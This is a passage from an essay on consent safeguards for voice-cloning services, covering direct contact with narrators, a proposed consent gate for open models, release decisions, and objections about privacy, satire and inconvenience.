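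Custom training takes longer and involves fewer people, so the developer can be more careful. A firm that trains voice models for 30 narrators can have somebody read 30 contracts. It should also contact each narrator directly, because a dishonest customer who supplies both the recordings and the proof of consent controls everything the developer sees. A short message from the developer explaining what it is about to make, and for whom, would expose a customer who had told the narrator that the recordings were for research.

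Openly released models are the hardest case because the developer cannot ask about consent after release. Hugging Face, which hosts such models, proposes building a "voice consent gate" into the software in *Voice Cloning with Consent* (2025). A language model writes a new sentence in which the speaker agrees to the use of her voice with a named model, followed by an everyday sentence with varied sounds. She reads both into a microphone. If speech recognition confirms the words, the system clones her voice from that recording.

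Cloning from the consent recording is a neat idea because it stops a cheat from combining one person's agreement with another person's voice. Hugging Face concedes that somebody could still generate the consent phrase with another speech system. It also published the code for people to adapt, so a dishonest developer can run a copy and remove the gate. The gate is still useful to an honest developer who wants to build a responsible application on an open model.

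The developer's main decision comes before release. It could publish a speech model with a set of voices whose owners have agreed, and leave out the part that turns a new sample into a voice. Someone who knows how to train a model could eventually add cloning back, but leaving it out would stop the far larger number of people who can download a program but can't train one. Since capable cloning models are already free to download, one more of the same quality would add little danger. A developer has a stronger reason to hold back a model that is clearly more convincing than those, or that needs much less of a person's speech.

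### Objections to refusing by default

Refusing can prevent some misuse even when other tools are available. A determined stalker or a well-organised gang will find another tool, but plenty of misuse is casual, and people who want to clone a colleague as a joke may give up when the website asks for her to read a sentence. The developer also has its own duty to her regardless of what other tools exist, just as a locksmith may not open a stranger's door because a burglar would do it anyway.

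Consent checks also collect sensitive data from honest customers to catch a few dishonest ones, and Speechify's new system keeps the consent recording. However, a cloning company already has to process the speaker's voice to clone it. Comparing two recordings of her adds much less risk than an opt-out list, which would hold the voiceprints of people who are not customers. The company should keep the recording only as long as it may need to prove that she agreed, and should not use it for training.

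Civil libertarians have more reason to worry about satire. If companies refuse to make realistic replicas of politicians, they will decide, through their staff and software, which jokes are acceptable, and they will probably refuse too much because a refusal seldom gets them sued. Asking whether the output would pass as real reduces this problem because it leaves cartoons, written parodies and obvious exaggerations alone, but the problem remains for realistic video. A satirist whose request is refused should be able to get a decision from a person quickly enough to matter before an election, and the company should publish how often it refuses such requests. Even then, these services will block some good satire, and its makers will have to use other methods, such as hiring an impressionist.

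The checks also slow everybody down. Speechify's developers have to make one extra request and have a sentence read aloud. That seems a small burden when the speaker is present, and if she is not, the delay gives somebody a chance to ask for her consent.
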